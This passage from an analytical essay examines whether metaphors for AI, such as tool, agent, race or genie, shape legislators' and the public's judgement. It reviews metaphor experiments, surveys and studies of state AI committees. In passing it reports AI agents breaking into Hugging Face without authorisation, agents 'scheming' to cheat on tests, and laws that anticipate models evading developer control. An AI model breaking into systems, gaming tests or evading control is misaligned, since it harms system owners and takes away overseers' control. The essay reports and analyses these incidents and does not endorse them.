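The main objection to all these comparisons is that talk of a rogue agent or an escaped monster shifts blame from companies to the AI. Emily Bender prefers the word "tool" for this reason. In a 2023 reply to the open letter asking for a pause, she, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues wrote that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

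Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he sued, the British Columbia tribunal that heard the case said the airline was in effect arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and in 2024 ordered the airline to pay him.

The reply is that some systems now do things that nobody told them to do, and a law written as if this never happens will miss such cases. No user asked OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, and over four days no employee stopped them. "The company misused its tool" describes this poorly, although "the company ran a dangerous test carelessly" may be a good description. *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026), written by the sponsors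 of the California, New York and Illinois laws, uses the language of agents for such cases. It describes "AI agents scheming" to cheat on tests and addresses its demands to the laboratories.

A legislature can accept that AI systems may act autonomously and still hold the people and companies behind them responsible. In the same autumn, California enacted SB 53, which recognises that a model might evade its developer's control, and AB 316, which applies to people and companies that develop, modify or use AI. Under AB 316, a defendant sued over harm that an AI system caused may not argue that the system caused it autonomously. The two laws are consistent because people can be liable for things they don't fully control, as a dog's owner can be for a bite the owner neither ordered nor expected.

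The other half of the objection is that talk of creatures draws attention away from present harms and corporate power. The legislators who talked most about superintelligence in 2026 do not fit this claim well. In the speech in which he called AI an emergency, Sanders also covered jobs, privacy, democracy and children, and blamed the money of "Big Tech oligarchs". Hawley has proposed bills on chatbots for minors and driverless lorries as well as on loss of control. They may be unusual, since both had been hostile to large technology companies for years.

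Apocalyptic language even made some Republicans more suspicious of the companies. According to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), they dismissed the warnings as a money grab but still trusted the technology. This is nearly the opposite of what the critics fear, but it is no better for safety. One senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously to Solender, thought that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The Democrat still supported a select committee on AI, because it would save other committees' staff from having to learn about the subject.

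## Experiments on whether a comparison changes people's judgement

Speeches and statutes show which comparisons legislators used, but not what they would have thought without them. Experiments can test whether a metaphor changes people's judgement, at least among members of the public. Researchers give groups of people texts that differ only in a metaphor, then ask everyone the same questions. If the groups are large and researchers assign the texts at random, a clear difference in the answers probably comes from the metaphor.

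### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first asked 28 people how a city should deal with a real wild beast or a real virus. Those who imagined a beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it, while those who imagined a virus wanted to find its source, look for a vaccine and teach residents better hygiene. If metaphors guide reasoning, people should carry these remedies over to crime, as Lakoff and Johnson's theory of entailments predicts.

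In the first experiment, 485 students read a short report about crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, and the other half read that it was a "virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The rest of the report, mostly figures for rising crime and murder, was identical. The students then wrote what Addison should do about crime. Two coders, who didn't know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher sentences) and social reform (better schools, jobs, a search for root causes).

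Among students who read a description of crime as a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about crime as a virus. That is a large difference for a few words, but most students in both groups still wanted enforcement. Writers on AI sometimes overstate the result. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) write in *From tools to thieves* that describing crime as a virus caused people to endorse rehabilitation over punishment, but in this experiment it only made enforcement less popular.

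Thibodeau and Boroditsky then varied the procedure in four more experiments, with roughly 170 to 250 people in each analysis. The table gives the share of people in each group who favoured enforcement.

| What people read and did | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|
| Several metaphorical phrases; wrote a remedy | 74% | 56% |
| One metaphorical word; wrote a remedy | 71% | 54% |
| Gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus", then read a report without either word; wrote a remedy | 64% | 65% |
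| One metaphorical word at the start; chose what to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| One metaphorical word at the end; chose what to investigate | 31% | 36% |

Most people did not always favour enforcement. In the second experiment, many asked for more police, which is ambiguous because an officer can arrest burglars or run a youth club. The researchers had also asked what a police officer's role was, and when they used those answers to sort the ambiguous responses, the share favouring enforcement fell to 59% in the beast group and 37% in the virus group. In the fourth experiment, people chose one of four subjects to look into (schools, the economy, the police or prisons), and most people in each group chose schools or the economy.

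The third experiment shows that the word "beast" has to describe crime to change people's judgement, and that merely thinking about a beast isn't enough. The last two experiments suggest that the metaphor has an effect only when it comes at the start of the report rather than the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that an early metaphor shapes how people interpret what they read next. If so, a metaphor would matter most when an issue is new to a legislature and its members have heard little else about it.

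Only 3% of the students in the first experiment identified the metaphor as important to their answer. Most pointed to the crime figures, which were the same for everyone. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the same two researchers found an effect even among people who could not remember the metaphor. So a senator who sincerely says that the word "race" had no influence on a vote could be wrong, and interviews with legislators would not establish whether it did.

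### The replication dispute

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers pointed out that these experiments had no neutral version, so they couldn't show whether the beast metaphor had increased support for enforcement or the virus metaphor had reduced it. The researchers added a third group, who read that crime was a "problem". They also suspected that other phrases in the report, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", reinforced both metaphors, so they wrote versions without those phrases.

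In four experiments, the first in Dutch and about a real town, participants read about crime described as a beast, a virus or simply a "problem", then ranked five measures against it. Each person's score was the number of enforcement measures in their top two, from 0 to 2. None of the experiments found an effect of the metaphor. In the fourth and largest, with 1,026 people, the average score was 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the "problem". The first three had only about 250 people each, and so roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting a small effect, but the fourth was large enough to have a good chance.

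In the first two experiments, participants ranked the measures both before and after reading. The average score rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States, whichever version people read. Steen and colleagues conclude that reading about crime makes people favour enforcement, with or without a metaphor. That is plausible, but the first ranking was about the country's ten largest cities and the second was about the town in the text. Some people may have thought that a town with soaring crime needed different measures.

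Thibodeau and Boroditsky, who ran the original study, replied to Steen and colleagues in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They blamed the classification of one of the five measures, which combined neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach. Both teams had counted it as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (entirely reform) to 100 (entirely enforcement), people rated it 59 in 2011, but a new group rated it 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore counted it as reform. They reanalysed the first choices of people who had read the original report in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment, together with those of 526 people in a new experiment of their own. Under this classification, 34% of the beast group and 30% of the virus group chose enforcement.

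The recoding changes the result considerably. With neighbourhood watch counted as enforcement, 52% of the beast group and 58% of the virus group in Steen and colleagues' data had put an enforcement measure first, the opposite of the prediction. In the combined data, neighbourhood watch was also the only one of the five measures on which the two groups clearly differed. The beast group was, if anything, more likely to choose jobs and welfare, which should have appealed more to the virus group. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had a good reason for the new coding, since a separate group of people had rated the measures. But the effect is fragile, because it changes direction when one ambiguous option moves to another category.

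They also ran a cleaner test, in which 521 people chose between more street patrols and better education. Most people in both groups chose patrols, including 61% of those who read crime described as a beast and 53% of those who read it described as a virus. That difference is barely statistically significant. Patrols were chosen by 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats, a gap nearly three times as large as the one between the metaphors, although in 2011 they had said that a metaphor could make more difference than party.

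Thibodeau and Boroditsky objected that "problem" is not a neutral substitute for "beast", because the substitution also changes how vivid and severe the crime wave sounds. They are right, but the same objection applies to comparing "beast" with "virus". The effect is probably real but much smaller than the first experiment suggested, perhaps 5 to 8 percentage points when people choose from a list.

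People can also recognise what a metaphor implies without adopting that view themselves. In the 2015 paper, participants read about two city officials, one who called crime a virus and one who called it a beast, and guessed which measure each supported. They tended to expect the official who said "beast" to support patrols and prison, and the one who said "virus" to support schools, jobs and neighbourhood watch. Similarly, a senator who hears a colleague call AI a weapon might learn something about the colleague's likely vote, even if the senator's own opinion does not change.

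### Fresh metaphors and the average effect

The crime experiments compare two metaphors with different implications. Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong (2022), in *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support*, tested whether putting a familiar metaphor in fresh words makes it more persuasive. American participants read an invented newspaper column, unrelated to AI, urging the United Nations to intervene in a conflict between two fictional countries. Depending on the version, the region would be "trapped" in war (a conventional metaphor), "entangled" in it (a fresher one) or simply "involved" in it.

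The first two experiments, with 331 and 301 people, found no direct effect on support for the policy. The third, with 608 people, found that fresh metaphors reduced support. On a seven-point scale, average agreement with sending troops was 4.9 for the fresh metaphors and 5.4 for both the conventional metaphors and the literal text. The researchers also report indirect effects: fresh metaphors make a text seem more novel, people like novel texts better, and people who like a text support its policy more. But the researchers controlled only the wording, not how much people liked the text, and people may have liked it because they already agreed with it. The direct finding that fresh metaphors can reduce support is easier to interpret because it depends only on the wording people were assigned.

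Ahrens and colleagues also summarise several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. One of them, by Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), covers metaphors in political discourse. Overall, these meta-analyses find that metaphors persuade people slightly more than literal wording does, and that the effect varies a lot between studies. For comparison, the gap between 61% and 53% in the two-option crime test corresponds to 0.09 on a standard measure of effect size, where researchers conventionally call 0.1 small. Because the effect varies so much, nobody can safely assume that a result about beasts and viruses also holds for "AI race".

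### Changing the words about AI, or the message

A test of a metaphor has to keep the facts and the speaker's attitude the same across groups. Otherwise it may measure the effect of information or tone. Suppose one group reads that AI is a genie out of its bottle and another reads that AI will cure diseases. If the first group is more worried, the metaphor may not be the reason, since only the second group read about cures. Experiments on AI differ greatly in how well they control for such differences.

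*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful of these experiments and comes closest to testing the effect of describing AI as an agent rather than a tool. Between January and May 2026, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages of real articles about either large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or the recommendation systems that choose what people see online. The researchers had edited each set of articles into two versions with the same content. One version stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". In the articles on recommendation systems, one version described the systems as influencing what people buy, and the other described companies as using them to influence it.

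Participants answered questions before and after reading. They ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for a harm. They also said whether people might lose control of AI, whether it would replace doctors and teachers, how much safety testing could achieve, and whether AI was good for society. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the wordings on 12 of the 13 measures. It was inconclusive on the remaining measure, AI's competence as a teacher.

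This result is relevant to the argument that human-like language excuses companies. The plainer text about recommendation systems described companies as doing the influencing, but its readers held developers no more responsible than the other group did. Emily Bender, who has made that argument, co-authored a 2024 experiment that Hou and colleagues cite, in which human-like descriptions did not affect people's trust in an AI system. These experiments give little support to the idea that saying "the AI decided" quickly changes whom the public blames, though a legislature may still have good reasons to avoid the phrase, such as accuracy.

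The result has limits. Participants read for less than an hour, and by 2026 they had presumably heard for years that AI "thinks" and "learns", so one text without such words may have had little effect. The edited articles were also mild explanations, and saying that a model makes decisions is a weaker comparison than calling it Frankenstein's monster.

Hou and colleagues gave a further 97 people a very different text, excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had less confidence in safety testing and thought AI was worse for society. The Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit a change than no change, was about 37 for safety testing and over 147,000 for AI's effect on society. Even this text did not clearly change people's views on losing control of AI, and it seems to have had little or no effect on how much responsibility they placed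 on developers.

The change in views on safety testing is less certain because the study had no comparison group for the alarming text and asked different questions about testing before and after reading. The question about society was the same both times, and the shift in those answers is hard to dismiss. The text warned that AI might "soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons", but it also changed the information, arguments and tone that readers were given, so nobody can tell how much the comparison contributed.

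In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman and colleagues used a nationally representative online survey to compare two texts about AI. One presented it as social progress and the other as Pandora's box, the container in Greek myth from which all the world's evils escape. People who read the social progress text showed more support for AI in their answers about developing, funding and banning it. The survey also showed some people pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing machines from films. The pictures affected opinion only in combination with the texts.

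The experiment compared Pandora's box, a metaphor similar to the senators' escaped genie, with "social progress", which isn't a metaphor. The two also differ in tone, because Pandora's box carries a warning and "social progress" is a favourable judgement. The experiment therefore shows that people who read a hopeful account like AI better than people who read an ominous one. That is useful to know, but it would probably be true even if the ominous account didn't mention Pandora's box. To measure the effect of the metaphor itself, the researchers would have had to compare it with an equally strong warning in plain words.

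The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports the largest set of tests. FrameWorks is an American nonprofit that advises campaigners on language. It surveyed 7,867 adults between July 2022 and March 2023, so most answered before or soon after ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation. Each participant read one short message or, in the control group, nothing. Some messages used metaphors, such as one explaining that AI "echoes" society's biases and another that it "amplifies" them.

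The echo message alone raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 1.75% compared with the control group, too little to distinguish from chance. A longer version, which added that powerful people have a lot of control in society and that AI echoes their interests, raised agreement by 6.5%. Both versions used the same metaphor, so the added claim about power is the obvious explanation for the difference. The amplification message raised agreement that biased AI causes harm by about 4% and lowered agreement that AI is unbiased by about the same amount, but only one of these results was statistically significant.

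The control group read nothing, so even a clear result could come from the message's explanation of what AI is and how bias gets into it, rather than the metaphor. FrameWorks would have needed a group who read the same explanation without "echo" or "amplify". It also tested 32 messages on several outcomes each, so a few of them would probably have passed the threshold by chance. The surveys also asked about policies, such as a federal department for AI, but the results FrameWorks published in support of its metaphors cover only people's understanding of bias. One message was similar to the comparison of data with oil. It described data as something that companies mine and that has little value while "untapped", but the published graphs include no result for it.

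Claims about the effects of "race" often rest on much less direct evidence. Stone, for example, cites several experiments as showing that metaphors are highly persuasive, then says that calling AI a race overshadows safety. For the second claim, Stone cites Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argued it carefully but didn't test it. Researchers could easily test it well by giving two groups the same account of American and Chinese AI development, with "race" in one version and "competition" in the other, then asking how much they worried about misalignment, misuse and concentration of power and whether they supported licensing. None of the experiments described here asked people to weigh those three risks against one another, so they don't show whether a metaphor draws attention from one to another.

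### The comparisons people volunteer

Cheng and colleagues instead asked Americans for their own metaphors. They surveyed about 1,000 people in most months between May 2023 and August 2024, and sorted the answers into 20 groups, partly by computer and partly by hand. The most common were a tool and a brain, at 10% each, followed by a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). About 4% of people mentioned a genie or a similar magical being, and 2% an animal. Only 57 people, or 0.5%, answered "thief", although AIhub's account of the survey listed it among the leading answers.

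None of the 20 groups is a race, a weapon, oil or electricity. The question probably explains some of this, since people were asked for a metaphor for how AI works, and "race" describes what countries do with it. But politicians and companies may also bring many of the comparisons used in Congress to the public rather than pick them up from it. Senators and people in the survey both compared AI to a genie, but the senators meant something that had escaped, while the people in the survey mostly thought of its magical powers. One of them expected it to do both good and harm.

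The survey also measured how much people trusted AI. People who called it a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and people who called it a thief trusted it less. Respondents' age, sex, ethnicity and use of AI tools accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. The type of metaphor accounted for another 3%, and how warm, competent and human-like the wording made AI sound accounted for another 6%.

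These figures can't show that metaphors cause trust. An illustrator who has lost work to an image generator may distrust AI and call it a thief for the same reason. Someone who happily uses a chatbot every day may come to trust it before calling it a friend. People also gave their metaphor before they answered the questions about trust, so having just written "thief" might have made them answer more harshly. Some metaphors also included a judgement of AI, such as "shoddy thief", and the participant who wrote that had presumably already formed an opinion of it.

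Changes over time don't show whether metaphors affect people's judgement either. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% during the survey, with "teacher", "friend" and "assistant" becoming more common and "computer" and "search engine" less common. But chatbots also became more capable and more widely used in those months, and Cheng and colleagues questioned different people each month. They say they cannot establish cause from their data.

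Randomly assigning metaphors to people would break the link between the metaphor and a person's existing opinion. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) describes studies that did this with individual chatbots, telling users that the system was like a toddler, for example, or a trained professional. According to Cheng and colleagues, earlier work found that people generally prefer AI when the metaphor suggests less competence. That may be because people expect little of a "toddler" and are pleased when it can book a flight, but are disappointed when a "professional" gets the date wrong. If so, a metaphor's effect depends on how the AI then performs for them, and a metaphor that suggests great competence can make people like the AI less.

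### What a small effect could do in a legislature

If 100 senators responded to metaphors as the participants did in the two-option crime test, a change of metaphor would move about eight votes. That would have been enough to change the result in September 2026, when the bill on data centres' electricity costs fell three votes short in the Senate, but not to change the outcome of the 99–1 vote against the ban on state AI laws.

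Eight votes is almost certainly an overestimate, however. Participants in these experiments chose between remedies for an invented city, and nothing depended on their answer. A senator has a party leader, staff, donors and voters to consider, and often a public record on the subject. The participants also read only one metaphor each, whereas Josh Hawley offered both the printing press and the atom bomb in a single question at a Senate hearing. Two opposing images might largely cancel each other out. The researchers measured opinions within minutes of reading, while months can pass between a hearing and a vote.

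Party loyalty is another reason for caution. Stone cites research as showing that metaphors can overcome fixed biases in politically divided communities. In the two-option crime test, though, party made nearly three times as much difference as the metaphor. A Republican senator deciding whether to support a kill switch that the president opposes faces much stronger pressure than a Republican survey participant.

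A small average effect could also understate a metaphor's importance. A gap of 5 percentage points can mean that one person in 20 changed sides and the rest didn't move. If mostly people without a settled view change sides, the effect could be larger on a new and technical subject such as AI than on crime, about which most adults already have opinions. Hou and colleagues add that a phrase people meet every day for years might have effects that a single session can't detect. But it might also become so familiar that nobody thinks about its meaning, as with "deadline", which once meant a line that prisoners could not cross without risking death.

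A metaphor might influence what legislators look into more than how they vote. In the fourth crime experiment, people chose a subject to investigate, and the beast and virus groups differed by 18 points. Committees make similar choices when they decide which witnesses to call and what to ask them. A chair who thinks of AI as a race may invite chip companies and ask about permits, and the members may then never hear from anyone who tests models for deception. The resulting bill could leave out misalignment without anyone having changed their mind.

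This is the most promising way to support the claim that metaphors direct attention, but the experimental evidence is thin. The fourth experiment analysed only 178 people's choices, and in their follow-up, Steen and colleagues asked about remedies, not about what to investigate. The participants were also members of the public who, unlike legislators, had no staff briefing them or lobbyists seeking meetings. A field experiment on American state legislators is more relevant.

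## What legislators attend to, and whether metaphors explain it

In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out, Purdue University political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy to test what gets legislators' attention. Their study, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), is the closest equivalent to the crime experiments with real legislators as participants.

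### Stories and facts in the inbox

The researchers randomly assigned each office one of six emails. Some emails contained a story about AI, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank helping with the study and linked to its website. Each of these three kinds came in two versions, one presenting AI as a matter of economic and technological competition and the other as a matter of ethics. In an article for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff give two examples of the stories, one about growing competition between the United States and China and one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The emails also included an invitation to a webinar that December.

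The researchers counted an office as engaged if somebody there clicked on the material, clicked to register for the webinar or attended it. Engagement was 34% higher than in the control group for stories and 28% higher for expert information. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 control offices had engaged, about 134 would have engaged with a story and 128 with expert information. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories were just as effective as expertise, even on a technical subject. The ethical and competitive versions drew equal interest, whatever the legislator's party.

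Offices in better-resourced legislatures responded more, and so did offices in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. The second result fits the idea that framing matters most when an issue is new. But offices in those states responded more to both facts and stories, so legislators there may simply have known less about AI and wanted to learn.

The experiment is weak evidence about votes, because a click is a very small commitment and an aide may have made it. Part of the effect may also come from the control email, since a think tank's description of itself is less interesting than most writing about AI. Equal numbers of clicks also don't show that readers drew the same conclusions. An aide who opened the story about China might have wanted fewer rules afterward, while one who opened the story about Williams might have wanted a ban on facial recognition.

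The experiment also did not test metaphors. The arrest of Robert Williams is a real event, and the emails described it in only one way. The competition emails were closest to the race metaphor, but they differed from the ethics emails in subject as well as wording. Neither story involved an AI system pursuing its own goals, so we can't infer from the equal response to ethics and competition how legislators would have responded to misalignment.

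Researchers at Penn State ran five similar trials on substance use, each sending between 5,946 and 11,212 emails to federal and state policymakers who had already shown an interest in the subject. Some emails included a personal story and others gave the information without one. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* draws a conclusion as cautious as its title. Stories probably help to get an email opened, but whether they affect what a legislator does afterwards is a separate question.

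### Five million tweets

Daniel Schiff also looked at whether members of Congress talk about AI in the terms the public uses. For *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024), he collected tweets from 2017 to 2019 and *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. He used keyword lists to check them for three frames: ethics, innovation (meaning AI's economic benefits) and competition between countries. A tweet or article could fit several frames or none.

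| Source | All AI messages | Ethics | Innovation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | 4,895,518 | 242,804 (5%) | 925,642 (19%) | 189,640 (4%) |
| Tweets from Congress | 1,477 | 413 (28%) | 417 (28%) | 187 (13%) |
| *New York Times* articles | 5,773 | 3,921 (68%) | 5,170 (90%) | 3,957 (69%) |

The newspaper's percentages are high partly because an article has far more room for a keyword than a tweet does, so comparing Congress with the public is more informative. Over the three years, the share of Congress's AI tweets mentioning ethics rose from almost zero to about half, and the share mentioning competition rose from almost zero to about a quarter. Among the public, the share mentioning ethics rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%.

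To look for influence, Schiff counted the messages in each week and tested whether Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did, after adjusting for trends in both series. In a second analysis, he added the newspaper articles and tested whether messages in one week predicted messages in the next two. The results were similar. In the first analysis, a large rise in public tweets (one standard deviation) was associated with about one and a half extra tweets a week from all of Congress, or 22% more than usual. The increase was 20% for tweets about innovation. The increases for ethics (13%) and competition (4%) were not statistically significant.

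Schiff concludes that the public influenced Congress only when people talked about AI in general or about its economic side. That may overstate the contrast. Congress as a whole posted only about two tweets a week on AI ethics, so the analysis could easily have missed a real effect, and the gap between 20% and 13% could be due to chance. The result for competition is clearer because it shows hardly any sign of public influence.

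Schiff warns against treating these links as proof that one causes the other. A major event might prompt both voters and members of Congress to tweet in the same week. People who use the hashtag #AI are also unusual, and probably keener on the technology than most voters.

Because the keywords identified only subjects, these figures don't show how many of the 187 competition tweets called AI a race. But Congress's interest in competition grew without any clear prompting from the public, which again suggests that race talk in Congress came from officials, experts and companies rather than voters. In an earlier dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI*, Schiff (2022) similarly found that experts mainly drove the emerging federal agenda, and judged that concern for ethics was partly superficial and absorbed into worries about innovation and geopolitical competition.

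### What 18 state committees left out

The most direct evidence on attention to the three risks comes from reports by state AI committees. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up a committee to study AI and that 18 of those had published a report. The researchers recorded every risk the 18 reports mentioned, however briefly, and compared the results with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 documents, most of them research.

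| Risk | State committee reports | Repository documents |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 0 of 18 | 48% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3 of 18 (17%) | 57% |
| Centralised power and unfairly shared benefits | 3 of 18 (17%) | 41% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 9 of 18 (50%) | 51% |
| Lack of transparency | 9 of 18 (50%) | 33% |
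| Unequal performance across groups of people | 9 of 18 (50%) | 17% |

The counts here are calculated from the researchers' percentages. For attacks and mass harm, the percentage is 16% in their table but 13% in their text. Two of the 18 reports would be 11% and three would be 16.7%, so 13% is impossible and the count must be three, with the percentage rounded down to 16% in the table.

Half of the committees discussed the misuse of AI for disinformation and surveillance, and eight mentioned fraud and scams. The committees mostly left out catastrophic misuse, and none discussed misalignment.

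Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The repository's compilers chose documents that classify the risks of AI, which naturally cover many of them. The committees had other aims. Eleven of the 18 wanted to promote economic growth and ten wanted to improve government services, and one report was only five pages long. A fairer comparison might be with research on chatbots in state agencies, very little of which would mention AI with its own goals. So the gap between 0% and 48% exaggerates how far the committees were behind researchers. Even without a comparison, though, it is striking that none of the committees' reports mentioned such AI, because several were meant to survey what AI would do to a whole state.

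All 18 reports left out misalignment, whichever comparison they used, if any, so the choice of comparison can't explain the omission. Illinois's committee compared generative AI with "electricity and the internal combustion engine", and Massachusetts's compared it with the space race. Migineishvili and colleagues say the reports treated AI as an unstoppable force, and New Jersey's did warn that the learning curve was "too steep to allow delay". The omission is still what one would predict from a committee that thinks of electricity, because such a committee will tend to think about adoption.

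The committees' mandates and the people they consulted explain what legislators attended to better than metaphors do. New Jersey's report drew on 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Most of the reports also date from 2023 to 2025, before AI agents had broken into anyone's systems.

The reports were also poor predictors of later laws. California's 2023 report on generative AI, one of the 18, passed over loss of control. Two years later the state included that risk in SB 53, after a report by a different group of experts. A legislature can evidently take up a risk soon after an official report has passed over it.

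### Party and office

Party is the most obvious alternative to metaphor as an explanation of what legislators attend to. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) reports a survey of 129 state legislators from 44 states, conducted in late 2021 and early 2022. Fewer than 2% of the 7,355 legislators contacted replied, and those who did were presumably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Republicans were somewhat overrepresented.

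Most of these legislators, in both parties, saw AI's risks as a problem. Asked to choose between two statements, 73% (76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans) said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than that they would not be too difficult to address. The parties disagreed about remedies, with two-thirds of Democrats preferring formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. They also disagreed about uses of AI that involved long-standing political disputes. Half of Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans.

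Votes show a similar division. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 1,700 votes by state legislators in 32 roll calls from 2019 to 2022. Democrats and liberals were more likely to support bills that protected consumers from AI, while support for bills to promote the industry followed no clear party line. Votes on AI were less partisan than other votes at first, but more partisan than average by the end of the period.

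In the largest study of this kind, *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched 1,514,950 speeches in 33 parliaments between 2023 and 2026 for discussion of AI and work, and used a language model to classify what they found. Even in 2026, fewer than 1% of speeches dealt with the subject. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55.2% were to invest in AI or speed up its adoption, 21.8% were to regulate or restrict it, and 20.6% were to train workers. Only 2.3% were to compensate people who lost out, although scholars of automation had expected compensation to be the main dispute.

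Conservatives and liberals mostly described AI as an opportunity. So did the radical right, even though workers threatened by automation often vote for it. The radical left was the most likely to call AI a threat and want restrictions, with social democrats and greens in between. Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to speak of opportunity and investment, even after the researchers controlled for party family, country and year.

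Ministers have growth targets to meet and opposition members have a government to criticise, so each side has a reason to describe AI as it does. If a speaker's job predicts how they describe AI, the description is probably not the source of their views. But Chueri and Törnberg coded threats, opportunities and remedies rather than metaphors, so this reasoning applies to metaphors such as "race" or "weapon" only by analogy.

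A legislator's party explains which remedies they prefer much better than which risks they notice. Republicans and Democrats co-sponsored the loss-of-control bills in Congress, Hawley with Blumenthal and Moran with Lieu. So something other than party must explain why misalignment reached Congress when it did.

### Opening the black box in Idaho

One law that Jacobson and colleagues studied comes closer than these statistics to showing a metaphor's effect. In 2019 Idaho became the first state to regulate the algorithms that help judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Supporters of the bill began by arguing that the algorithms could be racially biased. One legislator replied that such bias did not exist. A representative of the state's defence lawyers argued that the unfairness of cash bail mattered more, and called the bill a "solution in search of a problem".

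The supporters then changed their argument. Chaney, the Republican sponsor, told the committee that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". The legislature removed the requirement to show that the algorithms were free from bias, kept a requirement to make their documentation public, and passed the bill unanimously.

Calling AI a black box implies that something is hidden inside and that the remedy is to open it. The final law requires transparency and nothing more. This match doesn't show that the metaphor changed the law, because the transparency clause was in the bill before Chaney made that remark. The bias clause was dropped because opponents disliked it and because people doubted that anyone could verify compliance. The metaphor gave supporters a good way to describe what was left.

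They had other reasons to be flexible. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, had helped to draft the bill. Those companies lose business when judges release defendants without bail, which the algorithms were meant to help them do. The coalition therefore had reason to use whichever argument would win votes. Its director told legislators that transparency was the most important part "regardless if you can come up with some solution to racial bias or not".

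Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", or moving a new issue into the policy area with the most favourable politics. They see it in Colorado too. A 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI, which centred on racial discrimination, passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill on facial recognition covered schools as well as the police, had the support of six academics, and won some Republican votes.

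The choice of frame in Idaho was strategic, but it still had consequences. A legislator who remembers the debate as being about a black box may think the problem is solved once the documents are public, even if the algorithm turns out to be biased. Any effect metaphors have here is probably on what legislators do next.

### British MPs and the bus driver

Legislators also argue about comparisons. In October 2016, a House of Commons committee was examining the Digital Economy Bill, which dealt with children's access to online pornography, and members were unsure what an "ancillary service provider" was. Thangam Debbonaire offered the metaphor of a cinema that let children see pornography. People would blame the cinema and the ticket seller, she said, but not the driver of the bus that took the children there. Claire Perry answered that it depended on "whether the bus driver was paid for by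 the cinema".

Renardel de Lavalette, Andone and Steen (2022), in *The use of clarificatory metaphors in argumentative discourse*, analyse this exchange and two others from the same debate. They explain why such committees attract both metaphors and objections to them. The members are often not specialists and get little notice, so they need simple explanations, but their main job is to criticise the bill. (Gerard Steen also led the attempts to repeat the crime experiments that found no effect of metaphor.)

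In her reply, Perry kept the cinema and the bus but drew a different conclusion, so the metaphor didn't decide the matter for her. In doing so, she raised a useful legal question, whether a company that serves a pornographic site has a financial tie to it. The metaphor may still have shaped the discussion, because both MPs were now talking about who pays whom, and they might not have been if Debbonaire had compared the site with a library.

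*Figurative analogies and how they are resisted* covers an earlier committee, on the Education Bill of 2010–11, where members objected to analogies, including one from sports. It describes several kinds of objection and treats the ability to make them as a necessary skill, since an analogy can oversimplify its subject. The American senator Dick Durbin used this skill when he rejected the comparison between AI and nuclear power. Both British studies are limited to cases in which someone objected, so they can't be used to estimate how often a comparison goes unchallenged.

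Some metaphors are also easier to challenge than others. Renardel de Lavalette and colleagues distinguish deliberate metaphors, such as one that asks listeners to think of an actual cinema, from ordinary phrases such as "come to some form of understanding", which nobody pictures as a journey. "AI is like the atom bomb" is clearly deliberate. "AI race" often isn't any more, and a senator may hear it many times without picturing runners. If metaphors influence legislators without their noticing, phrases like "AI race" are more likely to do so, but these studies don't cover them.

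### Lobbying, voters, incidents and better models

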